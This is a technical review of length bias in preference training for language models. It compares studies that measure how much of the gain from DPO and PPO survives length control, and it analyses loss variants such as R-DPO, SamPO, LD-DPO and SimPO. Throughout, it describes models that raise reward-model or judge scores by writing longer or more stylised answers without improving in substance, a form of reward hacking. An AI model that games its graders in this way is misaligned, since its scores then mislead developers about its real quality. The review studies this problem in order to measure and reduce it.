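Calculating the share of the gain that survives a length control requires a model's scores before and after preference training, both with and without the control. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) reports AlpacaEval win rates for two models after DPO. Gemma-2-9B scored 70.4% raw and 66.9% length-controlled, while Llama-3-8B scored 39.5% and 41.8%. The starting models may already have had the same gaps, so these scores don't show whether DPO gained wins through length in Gemma or lost them in Llama.

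### An early test, measured in reward

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made an early measurement of this kind in *A Long Way to Go*. They used three preference datasets: WebGPT, where people chose between long answers to questions; Stack, where upvotes ranked answers to technical questions; and RLCD, where the rejected answers came from a model instructed to be unhelpful. For each dataset, they trained a reward model and used it to train a Llama-7B model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method.

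One study separated length from other improvements by sorting answers into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each bin. Suppose short answers always earn a reward of 1 and long ones 2, and training raises the share of long answers from 20% to 80%. The average reward rises from 1.2 to 1.8, but the average within each bin stays the same, so none of the gain survives the length control.

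The last two columns of the table give win rates against the model before PPO, in per cent.

| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Share of reward gain left within bins | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2.0% | 58 | 56 |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53.4% | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27.2% | 63 | 64 |

The 2.0% for WebGPT is fragile, because few answers from before and after training fell in the same length bins. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model made the lengths overlap more, and the shares were then 15.1%, 56.5% and 19.1%. Stack's higher share may partly reflect a length limit, since its answers were already close to the maximum before training.

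These shares are fractions of reward, not of judged wins. A share of 2% means that length accounts for almost all of the gain in the WebGPT model's reward, but a reader might still have noticed other improvements. The bins also have the same weakness as matching in the padded café example, so the share may be too low.

For the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gives the highest reward at a target length $L$:

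$$R(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|$$

The length formula's targets were 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A panel of prompted OpenAI models compared answers to 500 prompts per dataset. Answers from models trained with the length formula won almost exactly as often as answers from models trained with the learned reward, although the formula includes no measure of quality.

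This does not show that extra words alone won the comparisons. The researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. On WebGPT, these averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while answers from the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. The researchers suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the model lengthens its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, win rates fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, which fits that explanation.

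### Attempts to stop the lengthening

Singhal and colleagues also tried to limit length during PPO. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards kept answers to 128 tokens, and the resulting model still won 49% of comparisons with the standard PPO model, up from 42% for the starting model. Most of the judged gain therefore survived with less than a quarter of the added length. This is hard to reconcile with a reward share of 2% unless reward and judged quality are quite different.

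The same change worked less well elsewhere, with win rates of 46% on Stack and 41% on RLCD. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on WebGPT and Stack. Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model.

They then tried to remove the length bias from the data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. The table shows how strongly reward correlated with length among answers to the same prompt, and how often the reward model agreed with held-out labels.

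| Dataset | Length correlation, original | Length correlation, balanced | Accuracy, original (%) | Accuracy, balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 | −0.13 | 61.5 | 52.6 |
| Stack | 0.55 | −0.09 | 70.0 | 61.9 |
| RLCD | 0.67 | 0.62 | 80.0 | 73.1 |

Balancing worked on Stack, where the model trained with the balanced reward wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before PPO, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard PPO model. On WebGPT the correlation also disappeared, but the reward model was then barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, and the trained model won only 44% of comparisons with the standard PPO model.

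A possible reason is that some pairs influence a reward model far more than others. The researchers tracked the model's confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most of them. The confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. Equal numbers of long and short winners therefore don't guarantee that the two groups have equal influence.

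Another remedy was to pair an answer to the prompt, labelled as preferred, with an answer to an unrelated prompt. This teaches relevance and doesn't directly target length, yet it lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.43 on all three datasets without reducing accuracy. The resulting model won 58% of comparisons against standard PPO on Stack, where its outputs were about the same length, and 44% on RLCD.

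Length growth also depends on the trait being trained. A reward model that the researchers trained for harmlessness slightly preferred shorter answers (correlation about −0.3), and PPO with it did not make answers longer. Refusals are short and usually harmless. Training for candour could easily make answers longer, since naming a risk takes words.

### Judged wins against references of similar length

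In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, a later version of *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) measured the gain in judged wins. They start from the assumption that an answer's quality has two parts:

$$Q_e(z\mid x)\propto D_e(z\mid x)+H_e(z\mid x)$$

Here $z$ is the answer, $x$ the instruction and $e$ the judge. $D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the judge accepts the answer, which depends on properties such as consistency and toxicity but not on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the answer. It is estimated with conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the text is given the instruction.

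When GPT-4 was prompted to write biased, illogical or toxic answers, their entropy stayed roughly the same as that of its ordinary answers, but they won far less often. Asking for detail raised both entropy and the win rate. A prompt that asked for relevance, logic and detail together had a 70.2% win rate against GPT-4's ordinary answers. These experiments support the idea that quality and entropy both affect the win rate, but they don't show that the two effects are additive.

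The AdapAlpaca benchmark holds length roughly constant. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one under 200 words, one of 200 to 400 words, and so on up to 1,000. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same length range. This gives verdicts on real pairs of similar length, whereas AlpacaEval's regression predicts those verdicts.

Hu and colleagues used both benchmarks on TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO. Win rates are in per cent.

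| Size | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after | AdapAlpaca before | AdapAlpaca after | Words before | Words after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60 | 8.33 | 5.84 | 9.04 | 204 | 283 |
| 13B | 4.35 | 10.82 | 8.07 | 13.17 | 193 | 277 |
| 70B | 7.34 | 15.67 | 10.94 | 17.90 | 184 | 267 |

About 68%, 79% and 84% of the gain survives when measured in percentage points, and 53%, 56% and 67% when measured in log-odds. The units matter because the win rates are far from 50%.

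The control is also coarse. It compares answers of 210 and 390 words with the same reference, so DPO could still gain from length within a length range, which would make these shares too high. The references may also differ in quality. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that writing to a given length can change what an answer says.

They checked the benchmark against human votes on GPT-4's concise, detailed and quality-prompted answers, and the judge's win rates were within about 1.1 points of the human ones. They also argue that AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it differed from human votes by up to 24 points. That comparison is unfair, since people voted on answers of unequal length, while the length-controlled rate is a regression's prediction for answers of equal length. It differed from human votes against the length-matched references by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points.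 These gaps are still large, although the two measures fix length at different values.

### Newer models with the same starting point

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) gives the necessary scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and five models trained from it with DPO. All five runs took their prompts from the same collection of real conversations, but each used a different method to choose the preferred response. Two used reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM. The other three used a 72B Qwen model as judge. In one, it rated responses on four general criteria from the UltraFeedback dataset; in another, it gave a single overall score; and in the third, it used a checklist written for each prompt. The checklist run also used small programs to check requirements such as keywords.

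The table shows percentage-point changes from the starting model. Arena-Hard is another judged benchmark, and its style control adjusts for formatting as well as length.

| Source of labels | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, raw | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | +11.3 | +5.3 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| ArmoRM | +4.1 | +1.9 | −0.5 | +3.6 |
| UltraFeedback criteria | +0.2 | +2.5 | +1.5 | +5.1 |
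| Single overall score | −4.7 | −2.8 | −0.3 | +1.6 |
| Checklist | +2.7 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +5.6 |

On AlpacaEval, 47% of the gain survives with Skywork labels, 46% with ArmoRM and 33% with checklists. On Arena-Hard, the control makes every gain larger. It lowers the starting model's score by 8.5 points but the Skywork-trained model's by only 4.8, so the starting model seems to have depended more on style. We would conclude from AlpacaEval alone that length produced over half of the Skywork-trained model's gain, but from Arena-Hard alone that style had hidden about half of that same model's gain.

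The source of the labels may affect how much a model gains from length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compares labels from GPT-4o with a simple rule that prefers the larger model's answer. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels wrote answers about 200 characters longer and scored low on AlpacaEval. The researchers attribute the low score to the length correction. That is plausible, but if the score was also low before the correction, length would not explain it.

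*RM-Bench* (2024) compared how well reward models choose a concise correct answer over a verbose wrong one. Language models trained with the better reward models had higher length-controlled win rates relative to their raw win rates. This is a correlation across reward models, which may differ in other ways.

*MaPPO* (2025) proposes a variant of DPO and also reports results for ordinary DPO. After several rounds of ordinary DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a raw AlpacaEval win rate of 57.0%, apparently better than GPT-4 Turbo. Its length-controlled win rate was 33.8%, up from 27.0% before training. DPO therefore helped even with length controlled, but calculating what share of the raw gain survived would also require the model's raw win rate before training.

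MaPPO's advantage over ordinary DPO was 5.06 points before length control and 5.30 after, so all of it survived. Because the two versions' answers were about equally long, the control had little to remove. The result is therefore better evidence about the difference between two training methods than about preference training as a whole.

Length control can also change which method looks better. *AdaDPO* (2026) presents another variant of DPO and compares it with the original at 16 combinations of training settings. The variant had a higher raw win rate in 9 of them, but a higher length-controlled win rate in 13.

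### A gain scored by word overlap

Length can inflate a score even without a judge. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, used DPO to train Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both reads and generates images. They scored its descriptions of 200 images by how many facts each included from human-written captions. DPO on image understanding raised the score from 2.49 to 2.75, while the average description grew from 54 to 63 words.

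The scoring formula included a bonus for length and a penalty for very short answers. Without those terms, the gain from preference training fell from 0.26 to 0.15, so about 58% survived. Rao and Rachuri call the remaining 0.15 genuine content improvement, but that figure is probably an upper estimate, because the remaining terms count matching and new words, and a longer answer has more chances to include both. Across the base model and six trained versions, average length correlated with the original score at 0.97.

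On 500 questions with short answers, where length gives little advantage, accuracy rose only from 82.7% to 83.4%, or about three or four questions. This is consistent with a small improvement in understanding or with none. The longer answers are unsurprising because the rule that labelled the training pairs penalised short answers and rewarded extra factual content.

### Why the shares cannot be averaged

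The table collects the gains and surviving shares. Gains from AlpacaEval, AdapAlpaca and Arena-Hard are in percentage points.

| Study | What it trained | Measure and control | Gain without control | Gain with control | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B, WebGPT | Reward, within length bins | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B, Stack | Reward, within length bins | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53% |
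| Singhal and colleagues | Llama-7B, RLCD | Reward, within length bins | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27% |
| Hu and colleagues | TÜLU 2 7B | Wins, length-matched references | 4.73 | 3.20 | 68% |
| Hu and colleagues | TÜLU 2 13B | Wins, length-matched references | 6.47 | 5.10 | 79% |
| Hu and colleagues | TÜLU 2 70B | Wins, length-matched references | 8.33 | 6.96 | 84% |
| *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* | Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork labels | Wins, AlpacaEval regression | 11.3 | 5.3 | 47% |
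| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, ArmoRM labels | Wins, AlpacaEval regression | 4.1 | 1.9 | 46% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, checklist labels | Wins, AlpacaEval regression | 2.7 | 0.9 | 33% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, Skywork labels | Wins, Arena-Hard style control | 3.8 | 7.5 | 197% |
| Same | Qwen2.5-7B, checklist labels | Wins, Arena-Hard style control | 3.3 | 5.6 | 170% |
| *MaPPO* | Qwen2.5-7B, compared with ordinary DPO | Wins, AlpacaEval regression | 5.06 | 5.30 | 105% |
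| Rao and Rachuri | Janus-Pro-7B | Caption overlap, length terms removed | 0.26 | 0.15 | 58% |

An average of these results would suggest that about half of the gain usually survives, but it would have no clear meaning because the studies measure different outcomes and control for length in different ways. Length bins measure how much reward rose among answers of equal length. The AlpacaEval regression predicts how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's, while AdapAlpaca measures wins at close to the model's own length.

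The surviving share (the controlled gain divided by the raw gain) can also be misleading when the raw gain is small. With UltraFeedback criteria, the AlpacaEval gain was 0.2 points raw and 2.5 controlled, a share of 1,250%. Averaging the shares for all five label sources gives 287%, but dividing the total controlled change by the total raw change gives 57%.

Small errors in the starting model's score also affect the share. *MaPPO* reports standard errors of 1.0 to 1.7 points for its AlpacaEval scores. If the starting model in the checklist study had scored one point lower with the length control and nothing else had changed, the share would rise from 47% to 56% for Skywork and from 33% to 70% for checklists. The five shares are not independent results, because an error in the starting score they all use would move them together.

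A score missing from one study can't be taken from another either. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 36.2% in the checklist study and 27.0% in *MaPPO*. This difference is larger than most of the controlled gains in the table, and presumably comes from differences in how the two groups generated or judged the answers.

Even with identical measurements, the share of the gain that survives would depend on how much training lengthened the answers and how strongly the judge or reward model favoured length. WebGPT answers more than doubled in length, while Stack answers grew by about a quarter. None of the controls adjusts for hedging, and most of the training aimed at general helpfulness, so the café developer can't apply a share from this table to candour.

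### Tests that no judge scores

A length-controlled win rate is still a judge's preference, and the judge may favour other features of style. Tests with known answers avoid this. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, combined 19 existing tests of this kind into SOS-Bench, which covers world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They took three versions of Llama-3-8B, each fine-tuned on a different instruction dataset, and trained them all with DPO on the same preference data. These are the changes in points:

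| First-stage data | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard, judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

Judged scores rose in all three cases, while knowledge scores fell slightly. The changes in instruction following are too small to distinguish from noise, since each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The Magpie model did become safer, so DPO's benefits were not all stylistic.

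We can't calculate the share of the gain that survives from this table because the scales differ. A model could also improve in ways that SOS-Bench doesn't test, such as explaining things more clearly. Feuer and colleagues also tested the judge more directly, by altering the Magpie model's answers and having GPT-4o mini score them again. Adding a significant factual error to each answer lowered the Arena-Hard score by 13%, while compressing the answers as far as possible without removing facts lowered it by 63%. Readers may also dislike extremely compressed answers, but few would dislike them that much more than wrong ones.

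Newer studies also find that scores from LLM judges and scores from programmatic checks can move in opposite directions. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports results on IFEval, which uses programs to check whether answers follow instructions. On the strict count, the starting model followed all the instructions in 72.5% of prompts. Training on Skywork labels lowered this to 68.0%, the largest fall of the five runs, although that model had the largest length-controlled gain on AlpacaEval. Only the checklist run avoided a fall, at 72.6%. On a looser count, which tidies the answers before checking them, the Skywork model improved by 0.8 points, so some of its failures on the strict count may have come from extra text or formatting around an otherwise acceptable answer.

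*MaPPO* reports results on standard tests for two models before and after ordinary DPO. All scores are in per cent.

| Test | Llama-3-8B before | Llama-3-8B after | Qwen2.5-7B before | Qwen2.5-7B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 10.9 | 22.5 | 27.0 | 32.0 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 70.4 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 73.2 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 62.4 | 62.7 | 71.8 | 71.9 |
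| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 30.2 | 27.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 57.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.4 | 75.5 | 81.7 | 71.3 |

Llama became better at following instructions, which suggests that part of its judged gain was real. Qwen's judged score rose 5 points at equal length, but its school mathematics score fell 10 points. With MaPPO's modified loss, its mathematics score was 80.1%, so preference training does not inevitably cause this drop.

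To measure candour, the café developer could list the serious risks in each plan beforehand and count how many of them an answer names. This count would not depend on a judge's taste, and it would show whether the trained model mentioned the lease. But like Rao and Rachuri's caption score, it would favour longer answers, which have more chances to name a risk. She would need to report answer length alongside the count and check how many of the named risks are not real.

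## Why DPO lengthens answers, and what happens when its loss is changed

DPO can make a model more long-winded even when the labels barely favour length. Part of the reason is that its score for an answer adds up how much more likely each token has become than it is under the reference model:

$$s_\theta(x,y)=\beta\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

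Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $y_t$ is token number $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. Each term in the sum is a log-ratio, which is positive if training has made that token more likely.

Suppose training has raised the log-ratio to 0.02 on every token of both answers in a pair, making each token about 2% more likely than before. With $\beta=0.1$, a chosen answer of 300 tokens scores $0.1\times300\times0.02=0.6$, and a rejected answer of 200 tokens scores 0.4. The margin of 0.2 corresponds to a predicted 55% chance that the chosen answer wins. Both answers have the same log-ratio per token, so the whole margin comes from their difference in length.

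In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024), Lu, Li and colleagues argue that such scores are overestimated when the chosen answer is longer and underestimated when it is shorter, so pairs with long chosen answers contribute more to training. A larger margin actually lowers a pair's weight, because DPO multiplies each pair's update by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. A margin of 0.2 lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.45. But the update also adds up over tokens, and the longer answer supplies 100 more of them. The answer could have ended at any of those tokens but did not, so making them more likely also makes the model more likely to continue past 200 tokens.

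When the chosen answer is the shorter one, the sum also lets the model fit the pair by making both answers less likely. If every token becomes 2% less likely, a chosen answer of 200 tokens scores about −0.4 and a rejected answer of 300 tokens scores about −0.6, which is again a margin of 0.2.

The token sum explains the effect better than the account Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that the derivative of the loss with respect to an answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, and they conclude that long answers dominate training because their probabilities are tiny. But training changes probabilities only through the model's weights, and a given change in the weights moves a tiny probability by a correspondingly tiny amount, which cancels the effect of the larger derivative.

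### Small imbalances, answers twice as long

Park and colleagues were the first to study this problem in DPO. Although the chosen answers in their dialogue and summary datasets were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, the trained model, Pythia 2.8B, wrote answers about twice as long. Smaller values of $\beta$, which let the model move further from the reference, produced longer answers.

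On the dialogue data, the model's answers grew longer within the first tenth of the first pass through the pairs. Its win rate, with GPT-4 as judge, peaked at the same point. After that, only answer length and distance from the reference model kept growing.

Park and colleagues checked whether the model's own scores rose with length. The scores had little or no correlation with length on answers from the datasets, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in scores on answers the trained model had written. They conclude that the length bias emerges when the model moves outside the range of its training data.

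Some of that correlation is probably unavoidable. A model tends to generate tokens to which it assigns a higher probability than the reference model does, so the log-ratios average above zero and their sum grows with length. This would happen even if training had changed only the model's word choice. The finding is still a useful warning, because a developer who checked the scores only on the preference pairs would have missed the problem.

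### Adding a cost per token

Park and colleagues' remedy, known as R-DPO, starts from the goal of reinforcement learning, which is to earn a high reward while staying close to the reference model. They add a cost $\alpha$ for every token:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The model that maximises this expression is

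$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\alpha|y|}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\alpha|y|+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers and cancels, which leaves the new loss:

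$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)+\alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The added term counteracts the push toward longer answers. It is positive when the chosen answer is longer, which accounts for part of the verdict in advance and leaves less for the model to learn. At the start of training, both scores are zero, so ordinary DPO gives every pair a weight of 0.50. With $\alpha=0.01$, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer gets a weight of $\sigma(-0.5)=0.38$, and a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter gets 0.62.

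A small $\alpha$ can have a large effect because the solution divides it by $\beta$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\beta=0.1$, 50 extra tokens multiply an answer's relative probability by $e^{-5}$, or about 0.007.

Park and colleagues compare R-DPO models trained with a small $\beta$ to ordinary DPO models trained with $\beta=0.5$, whose answers had the same average length. They report that the R-DPO models' win rates were close to 20 points higher on dialogues and 15 points higher on summaries. The R-DPO models had moved further from the reference model, so they had more opportunity to learn things unrelated to length. At the same $\beta$, R-DPO made answers much shorter, while the win rate rose slightly on dialogues and fell slightly on summaries. Neither change was significant, which is still a good result for shorter answers because the judge favours long ones.

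*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) applied a length penalty over repeated rounds of DPO. Its 7B model reached a length-controlled win rate of 50.5% on AlpacaEval without writing substantially longer answers. However, the paper used only GPT-4 as a proxy for human judgement.

A more recent test was less favourable. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) trained two models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared answers. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, people chose the longer one about 73% of the time. The table includes their method, BA-DPO, which learns the size of the length correction during training, and Lu and colleagues' SamPO.

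| Loss | Tokens, 0.5B model | Length gap, 0.5B | Tokens, 8B model | Length gap, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 0.126 | 378 | 0.095 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −0.040 | 317 | −0.038 |
| SamPO | 421 | 0.088 | 383 | 0.061 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 0.019 | 344 | 0.034 |

The length gap is the model's accuracy at predicting people's choices when the answers differ greatly in length, minus its accuracy when they do not. A large positive gap suggests that the model relies on length. R-DPO removed 77–89% of the length that DPO had added, but its gap was negative, which Ferrara and colleagues interpret as a new preference for short answers. That interpretation is uncertain because, if people voted partly on length, a model that ignored length would also predict their votes less accurately.

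The evidence of overcorrection is clearer at a higher $\alpha$. The results in the table use $\alpha=0.005$ because the published value of 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens on this data. The shortened answers also used Markdown formatting more often, 70% of the time compared with 62% for DPO after adjusting for length. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that the pressure had moved from length to formatting. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar shift, towards overconfidence, when they penalised length in reinforcement learning.

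### Counting fewer of the longer answer's tokens

SamPO changes the token sum directly. It randomly samples as many tokens from the longer answer as the shorter one contains, and adds up only those. In the example with 300 and 200 tokens, both answers then score 0.4 and the margin disappears.

To test whether the sum causes problems, Lu and colleagues took two sets of 27,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. The chosen answer was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. They trained a 13B Tülu 2 model on each set and on the full dataset, then averaged each model's accuracy on five tests with known answers.

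| Training pairs | DPO (%) | SamPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| All pairs | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answers were shorter, DPO reduced the model's score for following instructions from 37.2% before training to 6.0%. We would expect this if DPO had fitted the pairs by making both answers less likely. SamPO prevented the collapse, but its average of 49.7% is the same as the model's average before training, so these pairs seem to have taught the model little that the tests measure.

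On AlpacaEval, SamPO had a length-controlled win rate of 17.6% and averaged 339 tokens per answer, compared with 15.0% and 372 tokens for DPO. In a separate test with a 72B Qwen model, human annotators found 78% of SamPO's answers acceptable, compared with 72% of DPO's and 70% of the model's answers before preference training.

However, SamPO does not reliably shorten answers. Its Reddit summaries averaged 70 tokens, compared with 54 for DPO, and on MultiPref its answers were no shorter than DPO's. This is probably because SamPO corrects for the number of tokens but not for the kind of answer annotators prefer. If they prefer detailed answers, training will make the wording typical of detailed answers more likely, no matter how many tokens are included in the loss.

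LD-DPO, a method from Liu, Bai and colleagues, gives full weight to every token up to the length of the shorter answer and a weight between 0 and 1 to the rest. A weight of 1 is ordinary DPO, and a weight of 0 ignores the extra tokens. Applying a weight of 0.5 to both models' log-probabilities for those tokens would reduce the margin in the example from 0.2 to 0.1.

They compared the losses on six starting models. Three of them appear below, with length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in per cent.

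| Loss | Llama-3-8B Base | Tokens | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tokens | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4 | 167 | 38.3 | 326 | 34.1 | 373 |
| DPO | 12.6 | 235 | 40.2 | 393 | 35.6 | 437 |
| R-DPO | 12.2 | 155 | 41.1 | 318 | 38.9 | 365 |
| SamPO | 14.6 | 200 | 40.8 | 368 | 37.1 | 399 |
| SimPO | 10.0 | 194 | 39.1 | 374 | 35.1 | 430 |
| LD-DPO | 16.8 | 144 | 44.0 | 308 | 40.9 | 356 |

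LD-DPO had the highest win rate for all six models, and its answers were 8–39% shorter than DPO's. Some of this advantage may come from tuning, since the researchers tried ten weights for LD-DPO but list one setting for each of the other losses. The best weight also varied, from 0.3 for Llama-2-13B-Chat to 0.6 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, weights below 0.5 lowered the scores and hardly shortened the answers further. Liu, Bai and colleagues conclude that the extra text contains things people really prefer.

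In the café example, the candid answer has 160 words and the flattering one has 60. Both methods can lose useful parts of the candid answer because they ignore meaning when weighting words. SamPO would count roughly 60 of the 160 words, picked at random, and would usually miss most of the sentence about personal liability. LD-DPO would count the first 60 words in full and give less weight to the rest, including the closing admission that the figures might be off.

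### Averaging over tokens

SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference model and require the chosen answer to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\Big)\Big]$$

Without a reference model, averaging the log-probability over tokens is essential. If every token has a log-probability of −1, an answer of 300 tokens totals −300 and one of 200 tokens totals −200. To put a longer chosen answer ahead, training would have to raise the probability of long text greatly. When Meng and colleagues removed the averaging, the model produced long, repetitive text. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 21.5% to 11.9% for one Mistral model and from 32.1% to 19.1% for another.

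DPO avoids most of this problem because it subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer answers. Meng and colleagues found that the rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability per token was 0.82 for SimPO without averaging, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. But DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's or slightly shorter, so this correlation is a poor predictor of how long a model's answers will be.

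SimPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO for all four starting models, by 3.8 to 6.4 points. The two methods' answers were similar in length, so brevity cannot explain the gain. The averaging doesn't fully explain it either, because setting $\gamma$ to zero lowered the win rate by 4.7 points for the first Mistral model and 1.2 for the second.

A developer can also average over each answer's length while keeping the reference model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes one such loss, LN-DPO, which divides each answer's summed log-ratio by its length. In the worked example, both answers average 0.02, so the margin is zero.

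Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, offers a justification for averaging when the labels come from an LLM judge. She assumes that the judge's reward is the answer's length multiplied by the reward the developer wants, so dividing by length recovers the wanted reward. She describes the derivation as informal and notes that it cannot connect the judge's reward to human preferences.

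The result depends on that multiplication. Suppose the judge instead adds a fixed bonus per token to an answer's quality, and two answers of 300 and 200 tokens both have a quality of 6. After dividing by length, the bonus is the same for both answers, but the quality becomes 0.02 for the longer one and 0.03 for the shorter one. The shorter answer therefore scores higher, although the two are equally good.

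Averaging can also make answers far too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on dialogues with SimPO, its answers averaged 15 tokens, compared with 250 with DPO. In one case, the dataset's preferred answer offered to provide links, but the SimPO model wrote only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to the starting model's 79% of the time, so the problem would not have been clear from the win rate alone. On Reddit summaries, SimPO's outputs averaged 32 tokens and won only 33% of comparisons.

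A short stock phrase can have a high average log-probability because its tokens are predictable, and SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training favors such phrases. Meng and colleagues did not see this collapse in their experiments, so it evidently depends on the model, data and settings. In the same dialogue test, DPO with an added supervised term also gave short answers, at 41 tokens, but had a higher win rate.

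### Win rates and lengths compared in 2026

The most recent broad comparison, *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 13 losses on two versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned only on example conversations and the other Meta's Instruct model. The paper's own loss, AttentionPO, gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to when it is asked which answer is better. The table shows Arena-Hard win rates in per cent for some of the losses.

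| Loss | Fine-tuned model | Tokens | Instruct model | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.9 | 1,254 | 37.6 | 580 |
| DPO | 38.5 | 921 | 54.0 | 533 |
| R-DPO | 28.7 | 731 | 55.0 | 524 |
| SimPO | 47.0 | 796 | 54.9 | 505 |
| CPO | 36.0 | 1,588 | 52.1 | 631 |
| AttentionPO | 49.7 | 1,157 | 52.1 | 553 |

R-DPO trails DPO by almost 10 points when training starts from the fine-tuned model and leads by one point when it starts from the Instruct model. That small lead disappears in the average of three rounds of evaluation, where DPO scores 55.3% and R-DPO 54.2%. The larger deficit may partly reflect the judge's bias toward longer answers, since these win rates are not adjusted for length. On AlpacaEval with length controlled, R-DPO and DPO were practically tied from the fine-tuned model (22.2% and 21.9%) and close from the Instruct model (50.5% and 49.0%).

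SimPO's length-controlled win rate was about 8 points above DPO's with both starting models, and its Arena-Hard answers were shorter. This is decent evidence for SimPO as a whole, but not for averaging the reward over tokens in particular. When Huang and colleagues added averaging to AttentionPO on the Instruct model, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 52.1% to 44.6%. They suspect that maximising the average reward per token reduces the reward for the whole answer.

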